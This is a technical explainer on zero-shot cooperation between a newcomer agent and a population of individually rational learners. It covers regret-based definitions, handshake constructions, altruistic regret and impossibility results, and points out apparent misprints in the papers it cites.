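# Zero-shot cooperation with a population of individually rational learners

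## What is the problem, and where does it come from?

Zero-shot cooperation means cooperating with a new partner without earlier joint training. In the strict sense, the agent also has no data on how partners of that kind behave. The problem belongs to multi-agent learning, a field between machine learning and game theory that studies decision-makers who adapt to one another. It arises whenever an agent built elsewhere, here called the newcomer, has to work with partners who already have their own ways of doing things. The partners form a population, which is a set of possible partner strategies with a distribution that gives how often the newcomer meets each of them. Members of the population may cooperate very well with one another, but the newcomer does not know how they do it.

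### Two surgeons

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that deploys an AI assistant as the second surgeon in operations that benefit from two. An experienced human surgeon may prefer to work fast, because a shorter operation helps the patient recover, while an inexperienced one may prefer to go slowly. In the paper's example, an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon each choose one of three paces. The first number in each cell is the experienced surgeon's payoff and the second is the inexperienced surgeon's.

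| Experienced (rows) / Inexperienced (columns) | Cautious | Balanced | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 7, 7 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| **Balanced** | 4, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 |
| **Fast** | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |

One operation played by these rules is called a stage game. Each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions together determine both payoffs. A player may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over actions. The game is general-sum, meaning the two players' payoffs need not be equal or opposite.

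A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own. Here they are easy to find. Against a colleague who works Fast or Balanced, each surgeon's best reply is Balanced; against a Cautious colleague it is Cautious. That leaves two equilibria without randomising, Balanced/Balanced with payoffs of 6 and 6, and Cautious/Cautious with 7 and 7. (There is a third, in which the experienced surgeon plays Balanced two-thirds of the time, the inexperienced one three-fifths of the time, and both are otherwise Cautious. It is worse for both, at 5.2 and about 5.7.)

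One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it leaves at least one player better off and nobody worse off. Cautious/Cautious Pareto-dominates the other two equilibria, so it is the game's only Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. Balanced/Balanced is still stable, because a surgeon who switches alone to Cautious drops from 6 to 4 if experienced, and from 6 to 5 if not. Two surgeons can therefore play Balanced/Balanced for a whole career, each choosing the best reply to the other, and never reach the better equilibrium.

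If patient, the experienced surgeon could lead the way out by sticking with Cautious, losing 2 per operation until the colleague follows and gaining 1 per operation from then on. But the surgeon needs to know the colleague's payoffs to see that the colleague will want to follow. In the problem that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues study, no player can see their partner's payoffs.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use experience to explain how the pair can go wrong, but the numbers in their table do not quite fit the explanation. They say that an experienced surgeon who mistakes the colleague for another experienced surgeon will choose Fast, and the pair will do badly. In the table, though, Balanced beats Fast for both surgeons whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to choose Fast, even if they are wrong about each other. The table does allow a milder mistake, in which a surgeon wrongly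 expects the colleague to choose Balanced, chooses Balanced in response, and the pair can end up with 6 each.

The original story works if an experienced surgeon gets 8 rather than 4 when both surgeons work fast. Fast/Fast is then an equilibrium for two experienced surgeons and their best outcome, worth 8 to each. An experienced and an inexperienced surgeon still do best at Cautious/Cautious, because the inexperienced one never gains from working fast. So the right pace for an experienced surgeon depends on their partner, and a wrong guess can lead to one working fast while the other is cautious, which gives each 3.

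### Histories, strategies and private types

Colleagues operate together more than once, so in the model two agents play the same stage game T times, where T is a fixed, finite number and each stage is a complete operation. The history is the record of everything both agents have done so far. A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that maps each possible history to a probability distribution over the agent's next action. (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues call this a meta-strategy and use "strategy" only for conduct within a single operation.) "Always be Cautious" is a strategy, and so is "start Cautious, then speed up if the colleague does". A learning algorithm is also a strategy, since it turns past observations into next actions.

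A strategy has to specify what to do after every possible history, and the number of histories grows quickly. If two colleagues each have three actions, every operation has nine possible outcomes, so there are 59,049 possible histories after five operations and about 3.5 billion after ten. This is why copying a colleague's complete strategy from records takes so much data.

An agent's type, written θ, is its private information, and it fixes the agent's payoff matrix G(θ). If an agent of type θ plays the mixed strategy σ against a partner's σ′, its expected payoff is

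$$\sigma^{\top} G(\theta)\,\sigma'.$$

Only the agent's own type appears in the formula, so its partner's type affects it only through the partner's actions. The agents see each other's actions but not each other's types, so an agent can only infer its partner's goals from how the partner behaves.

*On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives two practical reasons for making payoffs private. Companies that build agents separately do not have access to one another's source code, and a person may be unable to describe their preferences in full before the work begins. Both reasons seem right, and the surgeons example shows how hard it can be to infer payoffs from behaviour. A colleague who is Cautious in a first joint operation may be inexperienced, or may be an experienced surgeon being careful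 with a stranger.

### The question and the short answer

The theory assumes two things about the population that help the newcomer. First, every member is an individually rational learner, which means that, whoever its partner is, it will with high probability end the T stages nearly as well off as if it had played its best single action throughout, holding the partner's actions fixed. Second, any two members who play each other will very probably do nearly as well as in some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of their stage game.

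Do these two facts tell a designer how the newcomer should play? Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove that they do not.

Two surgeons who have never worked together might both begin cautiously. Over the next few operations, one moves to Balanced and then to Fast while the other stays Cautious, which tells them both who is experienced. This is a convention, a shared and possibly arbitrary rule that members use to work out who they are dealing with and which equilibrium to play. A second hospital might have a different convention, in which experienced surgeons work fast from the first day and anyone who starts slowly counts as a beginner. Surgeons in both hospitals learn rationally and reach efficient outcomes with their colleagues. A newcomer who knows only that much cannot tell which hospital it has joined, and opening moves that would correctly signal its experience in one would mislead its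 colleagues in the other.

Once the misunderstanding has happened, efficiency and rationality do little to help the newcomer. Efficiency describes how members do when paired with each other, and the newcomer is not a member. Rationality requires a member to look after its own payoff against an outsider, but it may be able to do that without ever revealing what it wants. The newcomer needs to know what its partner wants because its task is to assist, and in this model a designer judges it by how well the partner does.

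A guarantee that play settles down would not be enough either. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, AI agents that use Bayesian updating come close to a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated games. But playing Balanced/Balanced forever is also a Nash equilibrium.

The problem is considerably easier than the strict version if the newcomer can first study records of members working with one another, since those records contain the convention. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues still call this zero-shot coordination because the particular partner is new.

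### How researchers arrived at this model

The standard for efficiency comes from Powers and Shoham's 2004 paper, *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*. They complained that most work on learning among other learners never stated its goal, and proposed three criteria. Against a chosen class of opponents, a learner should earn almost as much as the best possible reply would. Against any other opponent, it should earn at least roughly what it could guarantee itself against the worst one. Against a copy of itself, it should do nearly as well as in some equilibrium that no other equilibrium Pareto-dominates. They also wanted the learner to meet these criteria within a reasonable number of rounds, and built an algorithm that does so when the chosen class consists of opponents who draw their actions from one unchanging distribution. The case that matters for a newcomer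 is a partner who also learns but is not a copy of it. Such a partner can fall outside the chosen class, and then only the second criterion applies.

In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010), Stone, Kaminka and colleagues challenged the field to build a single agent that can join teammates it has never met and whose programming nobody can change. They proposed testing the agent by drawing a competent team at random from a pool of agents, replacing one member with the newcomer and recording the team's score. Their opening example is a cyclist who falls badly in a park abroad. The strangers who rush over share no language and do not know who has a phone or medical training, but they all want to help the cyclist.

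*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting where agents can't even learn about their partner during play. Two separately trained agents meet once, with fixed policies and no data on each other. In the paper's smallest example, each agent pulls one of ten levers, and both score 1 if they pull the same one. With no way to tell the levers apart, they match one time in ten. If one lever is instead worth only 0.9, the other nine are still indistinguishable. Aiming for one of those nine scores about 0.11 on average, so two sensible strangers should both choose the 0.9 lever. Agents trained by self-play, with copies from their own training run, settle on one of the levers worth 1 and score perfectly in training. They fail to coordinate in cross-play, where each meets an independently trained partner.

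The injured cyclist and the levers are both common-payoff problems, because every outcome is worth the same to everyone involved. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) separates such team problems from mixed-motive ones, where each agent has its own reward, and counts cooperation with strangers as a challenge in both. In a common-payoff game, the newcomer knows its partner's goal because they share it, and its own score shows how well the partner is doing. The risk is that their actions don't match, as when two people pull different levers. With general-sum payoffs and private types, however, the newcomer's score may give no information about the partner's.

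The partners may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point this out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, where they relate the lever problem to the older question of how players choose among equilibria. The two surgeons don't face this difficulty, since both like Cautious/Cautious best, but it does arise in the game of Chicken, which Powers and Shoham use as an example. Two players each choose to dare or to yield. If one dares and the other yields, the daring player gets 4 and the yielding player gets 1. If both yield, they get 2 each, and if both dare, they get nothing. In one equilibrium only the first player dares, in another only the second does, and neither Pareto-dominates the other. One population may always let the first player dare and another the second, and both count as efficient. A newcomer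 who follows the wrong custom may dare against someone who also dares.

Research on the present model began with a negative result. In *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) asked what an agent can achieve if it assumes almost nothing about how its partner adapts. They proved that no learning algorithm reliably cooperates with every adaptive partner, even if the partner always forgives early mistakes, and suggested considering only partners who adapt for a reason. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) formalized this suggestion in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*. They extended the 2004 standard for efficient play from copies of an agent to sets of different agents, and required members of a set to learn rationally against every possible partner instead of a chosen class. They called such agents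 socially intelligent, a term borrowed from psychology, but noted that the model does not capture everything psychologists mean by it. In that version, both players still knew the type. They asked whether one agent could learn to cooperate with every socially intelligent partner, and noted that the 2022 result already counted against this possibility.

Loftin and colleagues introduced private types in 2024. They proved that the two assumptions are not enough by themselves and worked out how many recorded interactions a newcomer would need. The 2025 conference paper revised those theorems and added the table of surgeons' payoffs. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, also from 2025, applied the model to AI systems that converse with people.

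## What is assumed about the partners, and how is success measured?

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues measure individual rationality by external regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same choices by its partner. For agent i with type θᵢ, after a history h of T stages, that is

$$R_i^{\text{ext}}(h;\theta_i)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[G(a,a_t^{-i};\theta_i)-G(a_t^{i},a_t^{-i};\theta_i)\Big],$$

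where $a_t^i$ is the agent's action at stage t, $a_t^{-i}$ is its partner's, and $G(a,a';\theta_i)$ is the payoff that type θᵢ gets from playing a against a′.

Suppose the experienced surgeon from the hospital example works at a Balanced pace for ten operations, while the colleague is Balanced in four of them and Cautious in six. The surgeon earns 4 × 6 + 6 × 4 = 48. If the colleague's choices had stayed the same, the surgeon would have earned 4 × 4 + 6 × 7 = 58 by being Cautious in all ten operations, and only 38 by being Fast. The regret is therefore 58 − 48 = 10, or 1 per operation.

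The formal definitions put all payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, an agent is (δ, ε, T)-consistent if, whatever its own type and whatever strategy its partner follows,

$$\Pr\!\left[\tfrac{1}{T}R_i^{\text{ext}}(h_T;\theta_i)\le\varepsilon\right]\ge 1-\delta .$$

For example, an agent that is (0.01, 0.05, 1,000)-consistent has at least a 99% chance of finishing 1,000 stages with an average regret of 0.05 or less. Only the total regret at the end matters, so the agent could earn nothing in 50 stages and still meet the standard, provided it had no regret over the other 950. Members of a population can therefore use some stages to signal to each other or to screen out strangers.

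"Whatever strategy its partner follows" is a demanding condition because it includes a partner who knows the agent's learning rule and plays against it. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a short proof that no deterministic rule can satisfy it. Suppose that at every stage the action the learner is about to take earns 0 and every other action earns 1. The learner earns nothing, but it must choose some action no more than half the time, and playing that action throughout would have earned at least 0.5 per stage. A partner can create these payoffs in a guessing game where the learner wins by matching the partner's choice. In such games a consistent agent has to randomise, and δ covers the chance that its random draws go badly.

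In 2023, Loftin and colleagues also proposed a less strict standard, which compares the agent with fictitious play. Fictitious play is a rule that always picks the best reply to the partner's past play, and an agent can do badly and still meet the standard if fictitious play would have done badly too. The researchers thought real agents, including people, were more likely to build a rough model of their partner in this way than to run an algorithm that guarantees low external regret. The later papers, however, use only the stricter standard.

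### Efficiency among equilibria

Two consistent agents can still do badly together. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show this with a game in which two players each choose A or B. Both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If they both choose B at every stage, neither has any regret, because A would have earned nothing against a partner who always chose B. Yet each earns half of what they would have earned if both had always chosen A.

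An ordinary agent can get stuck like this. For example, it could start with B, keep playing B as long as its regret stays small, and otherwise switch to a learning rule that guarantees small regret. This agent would be consistent against everyone, and two copies of it would play B to the end.

The second assumption about the population rules this out. Write P(θ) for the set of Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria of the stage game between types θ = (θ₁, θ₂). Two agents are (δ, ε, T)-compatible if, for every pair of types and with probability at least 1 − δ, there is an equilibrium (σ₁\*, σ₂\*) in P(θ) such that

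$$G(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*;\theta_i)-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}G(a_t^i,a_t^{-i};\theta_i)\le\varepsilon\qquad\text{for both } i=1 \text{ and } i=2 .$$

Each agent's average payoff must be at most ε below what it would get in that equilibrium, which must be the same for both agents, though they need not play it. In the coordination game, only A/A belongs to P(θ). There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A a third of the time and earns two-thirds on average. A pair that always plays B fails because each player earns 1 less per stage than under A/A.

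The papers differ on when one equilibrium dominates another. Powers and Shoham use the standard definition, which requires that at least one player is better off and nobody is worse off. In the 2024 version of the theory, Loftin and colleagues discard an equilibrium only if another is strictly better for both players, and *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* uses the same rule. The 2025 conference paper switches to the standard definition but writes "at least as good" in all three inequalities, when one should be "strictly better". Read literally, every equilibrium would dominate itself, so all of them would be discarded.

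The choice of definition can determine whether a pair counts as compatible. In one of the conference paper's games, each player's payoff depends only on what the other does. The row player gets 3 if the column player chooses A and 1 if the column player chooses B. The column player gets 2 if the row player chooses A and 4 if the row player chooses B. Neither player can gain by changing their own action, so every outcome is an equilibrium. Under the standard definition, only the outcome worth 3 to the row player and 4 to the column player is Pareto-optimal. Under the 2024 definition, the outcome worth 3 and 2 also qualifies, because no equilibrium gives the row player more than 3. A pair that always reaches this second outcome is compatible under the 2024 definition, but under the standard one the column player falls short by 2 per stage.

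A population C is socially intelligent if consistency and compatibility both hold throughout it:

$$\text{every }\pi\in C\text{ is }(\delta,\varepsilon,T)\text{-consistent, and all }\pi,\pi'\in C\text{ are }(\delta,\varepsilon,T)\text{-compatible.}$$

The pairs include an agent and a copy of itself. Members can otherwise differ in any way. The formal definition requires the condition to hold only for some positive δ, ε and T, so the label means little without specific values for them. For example, with payoffs between 0 and 1, any collection of agents qualifies at ε = 1.

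### The prisoner's dilemma

A population can be efficient in this sense and still do something that most people would call a failure to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D), with these payoffs:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating whatever the partner does (3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). A player's external regret is therefore the number of times it cooperated, even if both players cooperated at every stage. Rescaling the payoffs to run from 0 to 1 divides this regret by 3, so a consistent agent can cooperate in at most a fraction 3ε of the stages, except with probability δ. If ε is 0.02, that is 6% of the stages.

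In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection leaves neither player with regret. It also counts as a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation, because the game has no other equilibrium that could dominate it. A population whose members always defect is therefore socially intelligent. Tit-for-tat players start by cooperating and then copy their partner's last action. They earn 2 each, which is more than enough to make them compatible, but a population of them isn't socially intelligent because they aren't consistent.

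This happens because external regret holds the partner's actions fixed. A player who always defected against tit-for-tat would actually earn 3 once and 1 from then on, or T + 2 in total, while cooperating earns 2T. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that accounts for how the partner would respond to the alternative strategy. By that measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret, because either could gain only by defecting at the last stage.

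Without further restrictions, though, no learner can keep that kind of regret small against every partner. Liu and colleagues describe a partner who either copies the learner's first action or does the opposite, then repeats that action for the rest of the game. The learner has to move before it knows which kind of partner it has, and a wrong guess lowers its payoff at nearly every later stage. Loftin and Oliehoek found a related difficulty in 2022 with their own measure, adaptive regret, which also takes the partner's reactions into account. An agent can, however, keep external regret small against any partner.

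External regret is a less short-sighted measure than it looks when the partner is consistent too. Arora (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, shows that it can conflict with policy regret, which counts the partner's reactions, so that any play that does well on one measure must do badly on the other. The conflict disappears if both players use learning rules from a suitable class. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a consistent partner, which keeps its own external regret small, will end up defecting whatever the other player does. Steady cooperation would therefore have gained nothing, so defection is a sensible policy among consistent agents. The drawback of the definition is that it excludes populations whose members cooperate because each of them would retaliate.

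### A population that meets both conditions

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that socially intelligent populations exist by constructing an agent that forms one with copies of itself. Loftin and colleagues built a simpler version in 2023 for the case where both players know the types. When types are private, the agents need a handshake, an opening sequence of actions by which members identify themselves and signal their types.

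Members agree on two things in advance. One is a convention s, which picks a Pareto-optimal equilibrium for each pair of types. The other is a code κ, which gives each type its own opening sequence of k actions. With N actions there are Nᵏ such sequences, so if there are ten actions, two stages are enough to tell 100 types apart. Each member then plays as follows:

1. For the first k stages, it plays the sequence for its own type and reads its partner's type from the partner's sequence.
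2. If the partner's actions fit no type's sequence, it switches to a fallback rule for the rest of the game.
3. Otherwise it plays its part in the equilibrium s(θ₁, θ₂) and keeps a running total of its regret.
4. If that total passes a threshold, it switches to the fallback rule for the rest of the game.

Checking whether a partner is playing the agreed action is hard when the equilibrium is mixed, as Loftin and colleagues pointed out in 2023. In the game of Chicken, for example, each player either dares or yields, and there is a mixed equilibrium in which each dares two-thirds of the time. A partner who follows this equilibrium has a 13% chance of daring in all of any given five stages, so five dares in a row would not prove that the partner had deviated from it.

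Regret is a better signal because neither player has any regret on average when both stick to an equilibrium. Total regret well above what chance would produce therefore suggests that the partner has stopped playing its part of the equilibrium. This test misses some deviations. If the partner changes its play in a way that hurts the agent but gives it no better action to switch to, the agent's regret does not rise and it keeps playing its own part. This does not affect the agent's consistency, which depends only on regret.

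The fallback rule is multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm. The agent gives every action a weight, raises the weights of actions that would have paid well against what its partner just did, and draws its next action at random in proportion to the weights. It can do this because it knows its own payoff matrix and sees its partner's actions, so it knows what every action would have earned. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, state the rule for losses. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability of playing action a at stage t is

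$$p_t(a)=\frac{\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_{s<t}G(a,a_s^{-i};\theta_i)\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\!\big(\eta\sum_{s<t}G(b,a_s^{-i};\theta_i)\big)},\qquad \eta=\sqrt{\frac{8\ln N}{T}} .$$

The learning rate η controls how quickly the agent reacts. In the coordination game with T = 10,000, η is about 0.024. Suppose the partner has chosen A in 60 of the first 100 stages. After rescaling, A would have earned 60 and B would have earned 20, and the agent now plays A with probability of about 72%. If the partner keeps the same proportions for 500 stages, the probability rises to 99%.

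The proof that regret stays small follows the sum of all the weights, W. At the start W equals N, because every action has a weight of 1. At the end W is at least exp(η × best), where "best" is the total payoff of the best single action, since that action's weight is part of the sum. And at each stage the logarithm of W grows by at most η times the agent's expected payoff plus η²/8, by an inequality due to Hoeffding. Adding up the stages gives

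$$\eta\cdot\text{best}-\ln N\;\le\;\eta\cdot\text{earned}+\frac{T\eta^2}{8},$$

where "earned" is the agent's total expected payoff. Its expected regret is therefore at most ln N/η + Tη/8. The learning rate above makes these two terms equal, and dividing by T leaves an average of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{2T}} .$$

For N = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 0.011, averaged over the agent's own random draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, the randomness of those draws adds no more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2T)), which is 0.015 for δ = 0.01. So multiplicative weights alone is (0.01, 0.026, 10,000)-consistent.

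The guarantee is much weaker over short relationships. For 100 stages the bound is 0.26, about a quarter of the payoff range. Two surgeons who operate together a hundred times could meet this standard without learning much about each other. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also show that no rule can do much better than a bound of this form in general, at least when there are many actions and many stages.

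The papers on social intelligence appear to misprint the rule. They put a minus sign in front of η although they work with payoffs, so the agent would favour the actions with the lowest payoffs. Their learning rate is √(8 ln(N/T)), which is the square root of a negative number whenever there are more stages than actions. The theorem meant to show that the agent is socially intelligent also gives a value for ε that includes √((T − k)/2 · ln(1/δ)) without dividing it by the number of stages. For T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, that term is about 152, although average regret cannot exceed 1.

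The argument itself survives. With ten actions, a two-stage handshake, T = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the agent's total regret against any partner has these parts:

| Where the regret comes from | At most |
|---|---|
| Handshake | 2 |
| Playing the agreed equilibrium until regret passes the threshold | 391 |
| Multiplicative weights after the switch | 107 |
| Bad luck in the agent's own random draws | 152 |
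| **Total** | **652** |

That is an average of about 0.065 per stage. The threshold is √(2T ln(2N/δ)), or 390, and the stage that crosses it can add 1 more. (The papers leave out the N, which seems to be another slip, because the agent has to track its regret against all N actions.) Two members who follow the equilibrium have at most a 1% chance of ever reaching this threshold. If they don't reach it, their payoffs differ from the equilibrium's only because of the handshake and the random variation in a mixed equilibrium. Both average payoffs are then within 0.02 of the agreed equilibrium's with a probability of at least 98%. The agent is therefore (0.02, 0.07, 10,000)-socially intelligent. The calculation doesn't depend on which convention or code the members chose.

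### Judging the newcomer by its partner's payoff

Neither condition sets a standard for the newcomer, whose score depends on how its partner does. Let the newcomer be agent 1 and its partner agent 2, and let

$$v_2(\theta)=\min_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\in P(\theta)}G(\sigma_2,\sigma_1;\theta_2)$$

be the partner's payoff in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for it. The newcomer's altruistic regret is

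$$R_1^{\text{alt}}(h_T;\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[v_2(\theta)-G(a_t^2,a_t^1;\theta_2)\Big],$$

or how much less the partner earned in total than it would have earned in that equilibrium. If two surgeons settle on Balanced/Balanced, neither has any external regret, since each is making the best reply to the other. But the partner gets 6 where the benchmark is 7, so the newcomer's altruistic regret is 1 per operation.

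The designer aims to keep expected altruistic regret small, averaged over the partners and types that the newcomer may meet. An expected regret of 0.05 per stage could mean that every partner loses 0.05, or that one in ten loses 0.5 and the rest lose nothing.

Powers and Shoham set this benchmark for a learner playing a copy of itself. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues apply it to the partner because they have in mind an AI assistant that need not be self-interested, although its partners are. They add that, in practice, an outcome with low regret for the partner should also have low regret for the AI. That is plausible for the surgeons, who both like Cautious/Cautious best, but it fails in games with more conflict. In every row below, the partner plays its best reply, so a consistent partner could settle there. Payoffs are per stage and in the games' original units.

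| Game | Newcomer / partner | Newcomer's payoff | Partner's payoff | Altruistic regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | B / B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defects / defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates / defects | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Chicken | Yields / dares | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Chicken | Dares / yields | 4 | 1 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the newcomer gets its best score by cooperating with a partner who always defects, even though this gives it a payoff of 0 and it could secure 1 by defecting. That may be harmless if the newcomer is purely an assistant and its payoffs represent nothing anyone cares about. It matters more if the newcomer acts for somebody, as an agent built by a company may, because a payoff of 0 can then be a client's loss. The newcomer's own payoffs affect altruistic regret only indirectly, by helping to determine which outcomes are equilibria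 and therefore the benchmark.

The last row of the table has the opposite problem. All three of Chicken's equilibria are Pareto-optimal, including the mixed one, which is worth 4/3 to each player. The partner does worst in the equilibrium where it always yields and gets 1. A newcomer who always dares will teach a consistent partner to yield, get 4 for itself, and have almost no altruistic regret. Learners do give in this way. In Powers and Shoham's tournament, their own algorithm always yielded in such games to BullyMixed, a strategy that commits to whatever will be best for itself once its opponent has adapted.

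The bar is set at the worst equilibrium because compatibility guarantees only that two members do nearly as well as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so v₂ is the most the partner can count on from a fellow member. The population's own members might fail to reach a higher bar. In Chicken, for example, the two players cannot both get 4.

But a particular population may do far better than this minimum. If its members take turns at daring, each averages 2.5, and their play is still consistent and compatible. A newcomer who holds its partner to 1 leaves that partner with 1.5 less per stage than it would get with another member, yet the newcomer's altruistic regret is still zero. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues describe their goal as an agent that cooperates with members nearly as effectively as they cooperate with one another. In a game like Chicken, an agent can have no altruistic regret and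 still fall far short of that goal.

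## What does each assumption give on its own?

If the partners are only consistent, even unlimited data on the population may not help a newcomer. If they are only compatible, data helps, but the newcomer may need a huge number of records before it can pass as a member of the population.

### Consistency alone

Two consistent agents end up close to what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hartline explains the idea with a mediator who draws a pair of actions from a probability distribution and privately recommends one action to each player. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if neither player could do better by committing in advance to a single action and ignoring the recommendations. If z(a, b) is the probability of the pair (a, b), the condition for player 1 is

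$$\sum_{a,b} z(a,b)\,G(a,b;\theta_1)\;\ge\;\sum_{a,b} z(a,b)\,G(a',b;\theta_1)\qquad\text{for every action }a',$$

and player 2's condition is the same with the roles exchanged.

Players in a repeated game don't need a mediator, because their history of play can serve as the distribution. Let z(a, b) be the share of stages in which the players chose a and b. Player 1's average external regret is then exactly the most it could have gained per stage by switching to a single action throughout. So if both players have average regret at most ε, their history satisfies the condition to within ε.

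Taking turns in Chicken is an example. Each player dares in half the stages and yields in the other half, and averages 2.5. If the partner had made the same choices, always daring would have earned 2 and always yielding 1.5. Neither player has any regret, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because no pair of independent mixed strategies produces it.

*Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games* (Monnot and Piliouras, 2017) also proves the converse by constructing, for any coarse correlated equilibrium, no-regret learners who converge to it. No-regret is the long-run version of consistency, meaning that average external regret shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Suppose all the probabilities in the equilibrium are multiples of 1/K. The agents agree on a list of K outcomes, in which each outcome appears as often as its probability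 requires, and play through it repeatedly. If anyone departs from the list, the others switch permanently to a standard no-regret rule. By the definition of the equilibrium, nobody has any regret after a complete pass through the list. Regret can therefore come only from an unfinished pass or from the fallback rule, and both add negligible average regret in a long game.

Some of these equilibria are bad for everyone. In the coordination game from the previous section, both players get 2 for A/A, 1 for B/B and nothing if they differ. Two agents could repeat a cycle of nine stages with one A/A, four B/B, two A/B and two B/A. Each earns 6 per cycle, or two-thirds per stage. Each faces a partner who chooses A three times and B six times, so always playing A or always playing B would also have earned 6. Neither has any regret, although they fail to coordinate in four stages out of nine and earn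 a third of what they would if both always played A.

An agent that averages less than two-thirds per stage has regret. If its partner chooses A in a share x of the stages, always playing A earns an average of 2x and always playing B earns 1 − x, and the larger of these is at least two-thirds. In general, consistency guarantees an agent roughly what it could secure against the most hostile partner possible.

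How much this matters depends on the game. Monnot and Piliouras compared the worst coarse correlated equilibrium with the worst Nash equilibrium in games where players minimise costs. With two players and two actions each, the ratio of their total costs is at most two, but if either player has a third action, it can be arbitrarily large. In the random games they generated, large ratios were rare and most games had little or no gap. A small gap is only mildly reassuring, because the worst Nash equilibrium can itself be poor. The coordination game has no gap, since its mixed equilibrium is also worth two-thirds.

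A newcomer can influence the outcome by playing the same action throughout, because a consistent partner must then do nearly as well as its best reply to that action. A newcomer that knows the partner's payoffs can therefore find the partner's favorite outcome and play its own part in it at every stage. With probability at least 1 − δ, the partner will then average within ε of the highest payoff in its matrix, which is at least as high as the benchmark for altruistic regret. The newcomer plays A in the coordination game, yields in Chicken, and works at a Cautious pace in the example of the two surgeons.

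So if payoffs were public, consistency alone would be enough to keep altruistic regret small. The newcomer's task is also easier than exploiting a learner, because a newcomer who knows what its partner wants can simply repeat one action. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within some fixed amount per round of the best sequence of actions for the exploiting player, even when that player knows both sets of payoffs and the learner's exact rule. This result holds for a broad class of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights.

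### Partners who hide what they want

When payoffs are private, the newcomer may not know which action to repeat. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.3 that, as a result, a newcomer can have constant altruistic regret per stage in the worst case with some population of consistent but incompatible agents, even with unlimited data.

The proof uses two games in which each player's payoff depends only on what the other player does. The first is the game described in the previous section, and the second reverses the partner's preference.

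| Newcomer's action | Newcomer's payoff if the partner plays A / B | Partner's payoff in game 1 | Partner's payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 / 1 | 2 | 4 |
| **B** | 3 / 1 | 4 | 2 |

The best outcome in both games gives the newcomer 3 and the partner 4. To reach it, the newcomer has to play B in game 1 and A in game 2.

The partner's action never changes its own payoff, so it can never have external regret, and every strategy it might follow is consistent. All members of the population could therefore play B at every stage, whatever their type. Members who do this are not compatible, because one player gets 1 when the best equilibrium would give it 3.

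A newcomer who joins them sees exactly the same thing in both games. Its own payoffs are the same, and so are its partner's actions. Whatever strategy it follows, the probability qₜ that it plays A at stage t must therefore also be the same in both. The partner loses an average of 2qₜ at that stage in game 1 and 2(1 − qₜ) in game 2. If the two games are equally likely, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 2q_t+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-q_t)=1 .$$

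If the newcomer tosses one coin at the start and sticks with the result, half of its partners lose 2 at every stage and the other half lose nothing. If it tosses a coin at every stage, every partner loses about 1 per stage. The average loss is the same either way, and no other strategy can lower it.

Records of the population don't help the newcomer tell a new partner's type, even if they include the players' types, because members of both types always play B. The records are useful only for showing how common each type is. If 90% of partners are of the type in game 1, the newcomer should always play B, and the average loss falls to 0.2. The problem can get worse with more types. If there were ten equally common types, each wanting a different one of ten actions, the newcomer would guess right one time in ten.

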